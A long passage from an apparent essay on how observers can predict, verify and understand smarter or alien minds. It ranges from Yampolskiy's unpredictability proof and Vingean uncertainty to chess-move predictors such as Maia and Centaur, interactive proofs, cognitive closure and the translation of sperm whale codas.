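An observer can avoid the feedback by keeping her prediction hidden, but the mind may work it out without seeing it. Ben never sees Ann's prediction for day 11, but he works it out from the earlier moves and from knowing that she wants to win. To keep a prediction hidden, an observer also has to keep the mind from learning how she makes her predictions or noticing what she does with them. For example, detectives who have worked out a burglar's routine can go on predicting him as long as they only watch. If they wait for him in a garden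 and he gets away, he will probably change the routine.

The feedback also disappears if the mind doesn't care about the prediction. A bus driver keeps to the timetable even though every passenger knows it. Some minds try to be predictable. If two friends lose each other at a railway station, both will probably go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it.

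## How much can a rough model say about a smarter mind?

The two friends at the station can predict each other because they think alike. An observer can't rely on this if the mind she is watching is much cleverer than hers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can reliably predict what such a mind will do, even knowing its goals. But she may still be able to answer some of her questions with a model that gets many details wrong.

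### Would a good predictor have to be as smart?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict those decisions could also make them herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

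Yampolskiy's proof does rule out one kind of prediction. If a weak chess player could name every move a champion would make, unaided and as quickly as the champion, she could play those moves and would be a champion too. The proof applies much less to an observer who has help or more time. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy. This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy, because she and the copy together play as well as the program. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that people can't predict a superhuman program's exact moves "without machine aid".

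The proof also assumes that being smart has nothing to do with speed. An observer could in principle work through the program's instructions with pencil and paper and find the right move after a thousand years. She would make the same decisions as the program, but few people would call her equally smart.

It also leaves out hindsight. A chess player who would never have thought of sacrificing her queen may see why it was a good idea once someone shows her the next three moves.

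Unpredictability is not a sign of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could surprise us by searching among options that people handle badly, even if it were less competent than a person overall.

Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and his proof is compatible with an observer who predicts 99 out of every 100 decisions correctly. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow, because we can sometimes be sure that a system will never do something without knowing what it will do instead. For example, a chess program that can only make legal moves will never move a rook diagonally, however strong it becomes.

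### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him nobody could write that story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, accepts that we can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, but thinks we can often predict what it will achieve. He calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. His standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning.

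Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer gives a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that 40 times in a game, the observer sees two plausible moves and can't tell which one loses. She gives each a probability of one half, so RandomBlue will avoid all 40 losing moves only about once in a trillion games. Deep Blue can usually identify the losing move and avoid it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should assume she missed something and expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make her expect to win sooner.

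She is confident about the result because she knows how Deep Blue chooses its moves, and she couldn't get that confidence by combining her forecasts of the separate moves. With unlimited computing time, she could work out the losing moves herself, and the difference would disappear.

This kind of prediction requires a known goal and a clear measure of success, such as checkmate in chess. The mind must also be much better than whatever opposes it. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, knowing that both are brilliant doesn't tell us who will win. In a very simple game, greater intelligence may give no advantage. A superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and the child may be able to predict its moves.

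Luck can also matter more than skill. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that each bounce in a game of pinball multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. So a smarter player may not be able to predict where the ball will go after that.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what the mind's past actions have achieved. A stranger whose games always end with the opponent in checkmate probably wants checkmate. But as we saw with the tea drinker, behaviour alone doesn't determine a mind's goals.

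Some predictions about a smarter mind don't depend on its having a particular goal. In an example from Arbital, we find an alien machine with superconducting cables. We wouldn't know what the electricity was for, but we could guess that the machine was designed to carry it efficiently. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

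Even a correct prediction of the result may leave out what matters most to the observer. A passenger can be sure that an expert driver will get her to the airport on time and still not know whether he will drive on the pavement. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and thinks most of them are undesirable.

### Beliefs and desires as a short description

The bystander predicted the dinner guests using what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

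In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett explains why he thinks this method picks out something real. He starts with a picture of 900 dots that form five black squares with white squares between them, and then changes some of the dots at random. Listing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. We can instead describe the squares and list the wrong dots. If each dot has a 1% chance of being wrong, that list takes only about 73 bits on average, by the binary entropy formula used for the table responder. With 25% errors it takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With 50% errors there is no saving, because no trace of the squares is left.

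Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and desires are descriptions of this sort. He imagines a chess-playing computer built out of gliders and other shapes in the Game of Life. We could predict its next move by updating an enormous number of cells, or we could ask what a good chess player would do in its position. The second method will sometimes be wrong, but it takes very little work.

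The coarse-grained models of cellular automata had to match the original exactly, but Dennett's descriptions can contain errors. One observer may therefore prefer a simple account of a friend that is wrong a tenth of the time, while another prefers a longer account that is wrong less often. Dennett thinks both accounts can describe real patterns.

The method may not work for an unfamiliar mind. We know roughly what a dog can smell and that it wants food, so we have a good idea of what it should believe and want. We might not know what an alien can sense or what it wants. It might not even have a single set of beliefs, if different parts of it store different information and rarely share it. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that appealing to beliefs and desires is of limited use even with people, since it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness.

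Dennett could answer, much as Davidson did, that a creature we can't describe this way has no beliefs or desires, but that answer doesn't help an observer who has to predict it. She can at least check whether treating the creature as rational makes her forecasts more accurate. If it doesn't, the creature's behaviour may still have a short description, but she may not have the words for it yet.

### Predicting chess players

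A model of people doesn't have to describe their beliefs and desires or copy their brains. Chess is a good place to test models that do neither, because websites store millions of games and each position has a clear list of possible moves. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a player has more than 30 moves to choose from on average, so a random guess at the player's move would be right about 3% of the time.

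*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network that learned to predict the moves of human chess players at different skill levels. Later models have gradually improved on it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia and several later models on the same 884,049 positions from online games. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, its successor Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, a different model called Allie predicted 55.9%, and the new Maia-3 predicted 57.1%.

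These figures leave out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and the moves played after someone had dropped below 30 seconds on the clock. They can't get near 100% for amateurs because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

Some of what looks like randomness comes from information the model doesn't have. *Otter* (2026) predicted 47.6% of moves from the position alone, and 55.2% in its full version, which also uses time and the earlier moves. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a model that differed mainly in whether their input included the clock. Including it raised the overall score by 0.73 percentage points, but by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left.

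The clock made a bigger difference to how closely the model's blunder rate matched people's. In positions where people were short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the model with the clock and 9.5% for the one without it. When Dziwniel and Lu told the model with the clock that the players had plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0% on the same positions. So an observer can predict quite accurately how often a player will blunder under time pressure without knowing which moves will be blunders.

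These results also complicate the idea behind Yampolskiy's proof, that predicting a mind is a matter of being as smart as it is. The strongest chess programs easily beat people, but Maia was much better than such programs at predicting people's moves. Intelligence alone wasn't enough to predict the mistakes people tend to make, which Maia learned from records of human games.

### Centaur and its shortcuts

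In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*), Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's choices beyond chess, across much of experimental psychology. They described 160 experiments in ordinary language, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on the descriptions. Training the resulting model, Centaur, took about five days on a single processor and added only 0.15% to the number of adjustable values.

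Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their score averages −ln p over all the choices, where p is the probability the model gave to what the participant actually did, so lower scores are better. The results are easier to read if we turn each average back into a probability:

| Model | Average of −ln p | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
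|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' specialised models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It also worked when some details of an experiment changed. After training on a game in which spaceships search for treasure, it could predict how people played the same game with magic carpets.

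In one experiment relevant to the objection about unfamiliar minds, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent with similar statistics in simple economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time. Human participants also found the agent harder to predict. Both seem to have relied on expectations about people that didn't fit the agent.

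Several critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur could beat those models even without a description of the task.

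Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and it beat them on two even when it saw only a list of earlier choices. It always did worse than with the original text, so it had been using some of the information about the task.

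The test with the false order is less damaging than it sounds, because the text still showed participants choosing other letters. A sensible person asked to predict their choices would also conclude that they weren't following the order. The list of choices is better evidence of a shortcut. But an observer who only wants to predict what people will do next has no reason to avoid shortcuts, as long as people keep behaving as they did before.

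A rough model can predict most of a person's choices and still fail to reproduce their behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two options, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%. The odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will usually be right, because players switch only occasionally. But if the model has to play the game itself, it will never switch, even after the odds swap.

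Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When it played the game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Namazova and colleagues found that in another game Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned. Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored its options in that game much as people do. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting people and imitating them.

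Other critics want an explanation of the mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. Both points are fair, but they don't count against Centaur's answers to questions about behaviour.

Centaur may even help with explanation. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used it in place of human participants to search for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. An automated system proposed theories, designed experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments on Centaur and rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the surviving theories on ten experiments with real people.

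According to the best of these theories, people look at the most reliable rating first and stop if it clearly favours one product, but otherwise weigh up all the ratings. Its squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Theories that the same system had found by testing people had an error of 0.018, but the system had developed them from the same ten experiments.

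Jagadish and colleagues think this worked because Centaur only had to be right about the differences between the competing theories, which didn't require imitating people precisely. They expect it to be less useful when the theories make similar predictions, or when the experiments are very different from those in its training data.

None of this shows how well we could predict a mind much smarter than ours. Maia and Centaur learned from millions of recorded human decisions, and nobody has such a record for a mind we haven't encountered.

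### Checking an answer without modelling its author

Sometimes an observer can do without a model of the mind, because she only needs to know whether its answer is right. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mathematicians knew that it wasn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole is said to have walked to the blackboard without a word and multiplied

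193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The result was the same number. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but his audience could check them in minutes. They didn't need to know how he had found them or whether he was a genius or just lucky.

Many answers don't come with such an easy check. An observer can check a much wider range of answers if she can ask questions and choose some of the questions at random. Suppose a friend claims that two wines taste different, but they taste the same to you. You can toss a coin to decide which one to pour, and ask him which it is. If he were guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers are good evidence of a difference you can't taste. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, turned this idea into a theory of interactive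 proofs.

Such a proof can even check a calculation that would take the observer trillions of years. Take the host with 100 guests, and suppose a powerful mind tells him how many of the 2^100 possible groups contain no two people who have quarrelled. Let xᵢ be 1 if guest i is in the group and 0 if not. If we multiply together a factor (1 − xᵢxⱼ) for each pair who have quarrelled, the product is 1 for a peaceful group and 0 for any other. The claimed total T should therefore be the sum of this product over all the groups. The host can check it as follows, using remainders on division by a prime p that is larger than 2^100:

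1. He asks for the total as a formula s(x₁), with the first guest's value left open.
2. He checks that s(0) + s(1) = T. If T is wrong, the mind can pass this check only by giving a wrong formula.
3. He picks a random number r below p, sets x₁ = r, and asks the mind to prove in the same way that s(r) is correct.
4. After 100 rounds, every guest has a value, and he works out the product himself.

If no guest has quarrelled with more than three others, the formulas contain no power higher than x³. A wrong formula can then agree with the right one for at most three values of r. So a false claim almost always leads to another false claim in the next round, until the host reaches one he can check himself. With a prime of about 10^31, the chance that a false claim goes undetected through all 100 rounds is less than one in 10^28.

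In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, showed that interactive proofs can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. For example, a mind that had completely solved a complicated board game with a limited number of moves could convince a much weaker player that White can always win. The guarantee holds even if the mind tries to deceive the player, and it doesn't depend on unproven assumptions like the one behind the keyed responder.

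The mind must be able to work out the proof, which may be much harder than finding the answer. The observer also has to state her question exactly. She can do this for quarrels and board games, but there is no formula for whether a new law would make people happier. And when a question has many right answers, checking one doesn't tell her why the mind chose it. An engineer can confirm that a bridge design will carry the traffic without learning why the designer preferred it to others that would also have worked.

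## Could an alien mind be beyond human understanding whatever the tools?

The host in the last example can be sure how many groups of his guests are peaceful without learning how the other mind counted them. Some philosophers think we could never do better than this with certain minds. They argue that an alien might have thoughts no human could grasp, even with unlimited evidence, time and equipment.

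### Rats and prime numbers

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which the human mind can solve, and mysteries, which it can't. He compared people with rats. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the idea of a prime. Chomsky thought human minds must have limits too. Children learn to speak from surprisingly little evidence, and he thought this was because they start life expecting language to have a certain structure. A mind with such expectations finds some answers easily and may never find others. He suspected that one of the mysteries is how people choose what to say and do.

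The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp it. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We find experiences only by looking inward, which doesn't show us the brain, and examining a brain shows us only cells and chemicals. He thought any theory based on what we observe in brains would contain only more physical concepts. But he didn't think consciousness was miraculous, and he allowed that other creatures might find the explanation easy.

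The weak point in McGinn's argument is the claim that theories can't introduce kinds of things we don't observe. Physicists describe electrons with wave functions, which are unlike anything we observe. McGinn could answer that physicists introduced wave functions only to explain what their instruments detected, and that no instrument detects experiences.

Even if McGinn is right, closure limits understanding more than it limits modelling. Suppose an experimenter puts a lamp at each prime-numbered junction of the rat's maze. The rat can now learn to turn right at the lamps, and it will run the maze perfectly without any idea of a prime number. It still couldn't wonder why there is a lamp at junction 7 but not at junction 9. Similarly, even if an alien's ideas were closed to an observer, she could use an exact copy of its program to answer any question about its behaviour that she could state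 and had time to compute, but she would miss the questions she couldn't state.

Thomas Nagel, in his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", argued that some facts may lie beyond human concepts even if our species lasted forever. A bat navigates by the echoes of its own cries. Imagining ourselves hanging upside down in an attic tells us at most what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does. The facts Nagel meant are about experience, not behaviour, mechanism or goals. Biologists can still work out how a bat catches a moth, even though they will never know what sonar feels like.

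### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no alien mind would be permanently beyond human understanding, because people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. If an alien's brain is better than ours only in speed and memory, he says, we can make up the difference with pencil, paper and computers, because any general-purpose computer can run any program given enough speed and memory. He says that people who think the gap might be of a kind that no such aid could close are really claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

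But running a program isn't the same as understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers without knowing what any of them mean. Searle used the story to argue that no program can produce understanding by itself. Many philosophers disagree, and some of them say that the man, the book and his notes together form a system that understands Chinese. But even they don't think the man has learned Chinese, which is a problem for Deutsch's argument. Similarly, an observer who runs an alien's program by hand may create a second alien that understands something, but she doesn't understand it herself.

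She would also need a great deal of time. The human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, according to Wolfram. Updating each of them once by hand, at one a second, would take about three million years.

A more basic difficulty is that a universal computer can run a program that isn't universal. A laptop can run any program, including one that plays chess, but a word processor running on it still can't learn chess. Even if the brain is a universal computer, the mind it runs may be unable to grasp some concepts. Surgeons may one day be able to change a person's brain so that she can think as the alien does, but that wouldn't show that she could have understood it before the surgery. Similarly, rebuilding a rat's brain into a mathematician's wouldn't show that rats can understand prime numbers.

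Deutsch also argues that this mental program lets people understand any subject by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, much as an alphabet can spell words that nobody has thought of yet. People understand many things that were of no use to their ancestors, such as why stars shine. This is good evidence that human understanding reaches much further than evolution required. It is weaker evidence that there is no limit, because we might never notice the questions we can't understand.

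The comparison with the supernatural fails as an objection to McGinn, because he holds that the explanation exists and that another mind might know it. An electrician could explain the lamps in the maze, even though they must seem like magic to the rat.

### Paper, instruments and colleagues

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis argued in 2020 that people who believe in permanent mysteries confuse representing something accurately with grasping the representation intuitively. Physicists can calculate a quantum particle's behaviour to many decimal places, although nobody can picture it. Boudry and his co-authors think that our intuitions may well have fixed limits, but that these limits wouldn't stop us from having an accurate theory.

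Boudry and his co-authors also object to judging human understanding by what a brain can do unaided. People write things down, invent notation, build instruments, use metaphors and share the work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Very few people have understood all of it, but mathematicians regularly rely on it. Since we can combine such aids in endlessly many ways, Boudry and his co-authors say that anyone who declares a question unanswerable should show that no combination would help.

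That is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who thinks a particular question is beyond us, but it doesn't show that every question is within our reach. Even endlessly many combinations can leave some results out, just as adding even numbers together never gives an odd one.

Having more concepts than we do wouldn't by itself put an alien mind beyond our understanding. Wolfram estimates that human languages have about 30,000 common words, whereas an artificial neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which we have no word for. But 30,000 words can form 900 million pairs, so two words would be enough to label each concept in a mind that had ten million.

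Explaining the labels is harder, because some concepts only make sense to people who already know others. Wolfram has spent decades designing a programming language, and he finds that people usually need months or years of working with particular cases before they can use a more abstract construct. They can normally move up only one level of abstraction at a time. He expects that a much bigger brain could give us a rough, simplified account of its thoughts, but we might miss whole layers of them, like a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

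Tools can help us act without climbing the levels. Wolfram mentions that people never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying. The pilot now chooses a direction and the controller works out what each of the four rotors has to do. Like the rat with the lamps, she succeeds without following the calculation. But the human engineers who designed her controller understood it. If the alien alone could build the device we needed, we would have to trust the alien.

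### Thought that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking was even coherent. In his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", he argued that believing in one means believing in a language that is largely true but that we could never translate, and that we can't make sense of truth without translation. We know what it takes for "Schnee ist weiß" to be true, for example, because we know it means that snow is white. If we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no reason to call them true or false, and therefore no reason to think they were a language.

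Nagel replied in 1986 with the example of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can't understand general relativity, even when someone explains it patiently. If everyone were like this, relativity would still be true, and visitors from another planet might know it. A philosopher with a mental age of nine who used Davidson's argument would wrongly conclude that there was nothing in the visitors' physics to understand.

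Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds would be able to translate what the visitors said about food and the weather, so the visitors' language would be at least partly translatable. That seems right, but it makes his conclusion much less useful to an observer, who may be able to translate everything except what she most needs to know.

We can also have evidence of thought without being able to translate it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars are sure that it is writing. They know that people produced it, and they can read its numerals. We would know much less about an alien script. But if a group of creatures exchanged signals while building a spaceship, and the work stopped whenever we jammed the signals, we could reasonably think that the signals carried instructions.

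### Would aliens have the same basic ideas?

The numerals in Linear A were easy to read because all accountants have to count. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that aliens would share many of our ideas, including those about numbers, for a similar reason. He admitted that his arguments were very weak but presented them more boldly for brevity.

His first argument, from economy, is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, so it needs some way of keeping track of things and goals. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 subsets, or about a quadrillion. A creature that didn't group some features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience.

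His second argument is that simple ideas are sparse. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list all possible Turing machines, starting with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or looped. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a row of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that any evolving mind that tries out simple processes will come across arithmetic long before it finds anything that merely resembles arithmetic.

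Arithmetic is so rigid that one small change forces others. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but they don't work for counting sheep. Minsky thought this rigidity was why people can communicate perfectly about numbers even when their minds differ in other ways. He was optimistic about Lincos, a language for talking to aliens that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal built up from elementary mathematics.

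The survey of Turing machines is only weak evidence about minds. Minsky and Bobrow looked at a few thousand very small machines, and we saw earlier that no one could analyse some machines with just five working states until 2024. Minsky accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. The idea of an object may also be less universal than he thought. Wolfram suggests it might matter little to a creature that mainly senses flowing fluids.

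A more serious objection is that two minds can share all of these ideas and still want different things, as when a buyer and a seller agree about arithmetic but disagree about the price. Minsky said that two people needn't worry about meaning different things by the same word, because one meaning would probably be vastly more complicated and both would learn the simpler one. This argument doesn't apply to goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's goals and their exact opposites can explain the same behaviour about equally simply. Sparseness might lead us to expect that an alien has goals, but it might not help us find out which ones.

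Minsky conceded that his arguments hold only if the aliens want to communicate with us, and that the arguments may apply only to minds that still worry about survival and controlling their surroundings. He thought that if aliens had evolved far beyond that stage, their concerns might be unintelligible to us.

### Translation without a dictionary

If aliens think about some of the same things as we do, an observer might be able to learn their language without a teacher. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent pseudorandom functions and interactive proofs, and her three co-authors are members of Project CETI, which studies sperm whales.

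Computers can already translate between some pairs of human languages without seeing any translated sentences. A small example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows how. The four English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny shrimp-like animals). The three Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, like "sharks" in English, so it should mean "shark". Then "eog", which appears with "siarc", must mean "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

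Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation from whale to English by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both. Some of what whales communicate may have no English equivalent, in which case she might have to write "something about echolocation". They add that she may be able to do better, because people born blind understand verbs about vision as accurately as sighted people do. This suggests that the gap in experience Nagel described need not cause an equally large gap in language.

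The learner has a collection of whale texts, a list of possible translators and a way of rating how plausible an English text is as something a whale might communicate. She chooses the translator whose output is the most plausible overall. A wrong translator tends to produce less plausible text. For example, the language model GPT-3 rated a short text about a trip to a reef with sea turtles about 10,000 times as probable as a version that began with a trip to the ocean basin and then mentioned the turtles at the reef.

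Goldwasser and colleagues proved how accurate this method is in two simplified models of language. In the first, each sentence links two things, as "sharks eat salmon" does. Let n be the number of things the English texts mention, r the number the whales mention, d the average number of links per thing and m the number of whale sentences the learner has. The two languages have the same links with probability α, and otherwise their links are unrelated. Then, with at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that she mistranslates is at most

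c [ log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) ],

where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as she collects more sentences, but the first doesn't. If two animals eat and avoid exactly the same things, for example, no number of sentences about eating will distinguish them. The first term shrinks only if there are more links per thing, so a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one. This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to understand a complex mind.

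If α, the measure of common ground, falls from one half to one tenth, the learner needs 25 times as many links per thing and 25 times as many sentences for the same guarantee. The constants in the proof are also large, so when α is one half, it guarantees 90% accuracy only for languages that mention at least about 210,000 things, even with the most favourable density of links. The method may do much better than the guarantee, though. In simulations with at most ten things, Goldwasser and colleagues found that accuracy improved with complexity, as the theory predicts.

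Their second model makes no assumption about grammar. It relies on both languages leaving out some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If a random share α of all texts is nonsense in both, and there are N possible translators, the error is at most

(6/α) · max(1/m, 16/T) · ln(6N/δ),

where T is the number of texts the source language could contain before removing the nonsense, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. As in Valiant's theory of learning, the number of candidates matters only through its logarithm. But even that can require a lot of data. With α at one half, its maximum in the theorem, and δ at one in a hundred, 10,000 texts guarantee 90% accuracy only if the learner can describe every candidate translator in about 111 bits, or 14 typed characters. A translator of a million bits, which is still tiny, would need about 83 million texts. Goldwasser and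 colleagues also prove that, for some sets of translators, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The theory leaves out the computing time needed to find the best translator, which can be enormous in the worst case. It also assumes that a correct translator exists and is on the learner's list, and that the learner never rates a correct translation as impossible. These assumptions are easier to accept for whales than for extraterrestrials. We know whales nurse their calves, avoid orcas and dive for squid, so we can guess what they might discuss. But all we might know about an extraterrestrial is that it obeys the laws of physics.

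A translator that seems to work might still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. This would be like Alice's mistaken theory of human sincerity, except that both sides would be mistaken.

### What sperm whales say

Sperm whales are a good test of how well we can understand an unfamiliar mind. They have large brains, live in stable families, and exchange short series of clicks called codas, which differ between clans. For decades researchers classified codas by the number and timing of their clicks, but recently they have found much more structure.

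Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, analysed 1,214 codas from whales wearing recording tags and found two kinds. The clicks in a-codas have one strong resonance, at about 5,800 Hz, while the clicks in i-codas have two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. People also distinguish the vowels "a" and "i" by their resonances. The clicks within a coda were nearly always of the same kind, which suggested to the researchers that the whales control the difference.

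Marine biologists have sharply criticised this interpretation, according to Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. They think the patterns more likely come from the recording equipment or are a by-product of how alert the whales are.

A follow-up study, *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), reported more parallels with human speech. It found that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, that i-codas come in a short and a long form, and that a mismatched click at the edge of a coda often matches the neighbouring coda, much as people blend neighbouring sounds when they speak. These regularities make it harder to dismiss the two kinds of coda as random variation, but they don't show that the difference means anything to a whale. Beguš told Scientific American, in *Sperm whales may make their own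 vowel sounds, similar to human language*, "We don't know for certain whether they carry meaning."

Connecting sounds with events might help reveal what the sounds mean. *Baleias-cachalote mudam forma de se comunicar quando percebe barulho de navios* (Almeida, 2026) describes a study of more than 10,000 codas recorded near Dominica, which found that whales produced more a-codas and left shorter gaps between clicks when ships were nearby. The researchers could detect a ship from the pattern of the codas. They don't know whether the whales change their codas on purpose or the noise affects how they produce them. The whales might be commenting on the ship, raising their voices or just becoming more alert, as the critics of the vowel study suggested.

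Comparisons with human conversation can also mislead. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, found that whales in a public set of recordings took turns less often than chance would predict, though researchers often picture them doing so. One whale began a coda within two seconds after another had finished in 13.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% when he shuffled the gaps between each whale's codas. The whales also overlapped more often than in other kinds of shuffled data. The result comes from a preprint and depends on the whales being fairly close together, because a one-second delay in the sound's arrival could account for it.

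Researchers are still far from translating sperm whale codas. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (October 2026) calls working out what codas encode a central goal of the field. According to a Gizmodo article reposted on SoylentNews, Beguš hopes his team will understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping.

This slow progress isn't evidence that whales' thoughts are beyond our understanding. Sperm whales spend only about ten minutes of every hour near the surface, and it is hard to see what they do the rest of the time. Ten thousand codas is also very little data by the standards of Goldwasser's theory. The new discoveries about sound may not make translation easier, because in the theory a language's complexity depends on how many different statements it contains about each thing, not on how many kinds of sound it has. Whales may use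 codas to identify families and express moods without stating anything.

### What an observer of extraterrestrials would lack

An observer of extraterrestrials would mainly lack access and observations. She couldn't open an alien's brain or watch what it did after receiving a message, as whale researchers can sometimes do. She would see only what the aliens chose to send or failed to hide.

Asking the aliens questions would be slow. Even if they lived near the closest star, 4.2 light years away, each question and answer would take about eight and a half years, so she could complete only five exchanges in fifty years. She could put a million questions in each message, but she would have to wait for the answers before she could use them to choose better questions. If the aliens lived a hundred light years away, the first answer would take two centuries to arrive.

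Storage would be less of a problem, because a signal of a million bits a second would take about 32 years to fill the 10^15 bits that our observer of the three responders could store. She might run short of computing time, though, because searching through possible translators could take too long even if the signal contained enough evidence to identify the right one. How accurate a translation she needed would depend on its purpose. A rough one would do for exchanging mathematics, but not for deciding whether to reveal where we live.

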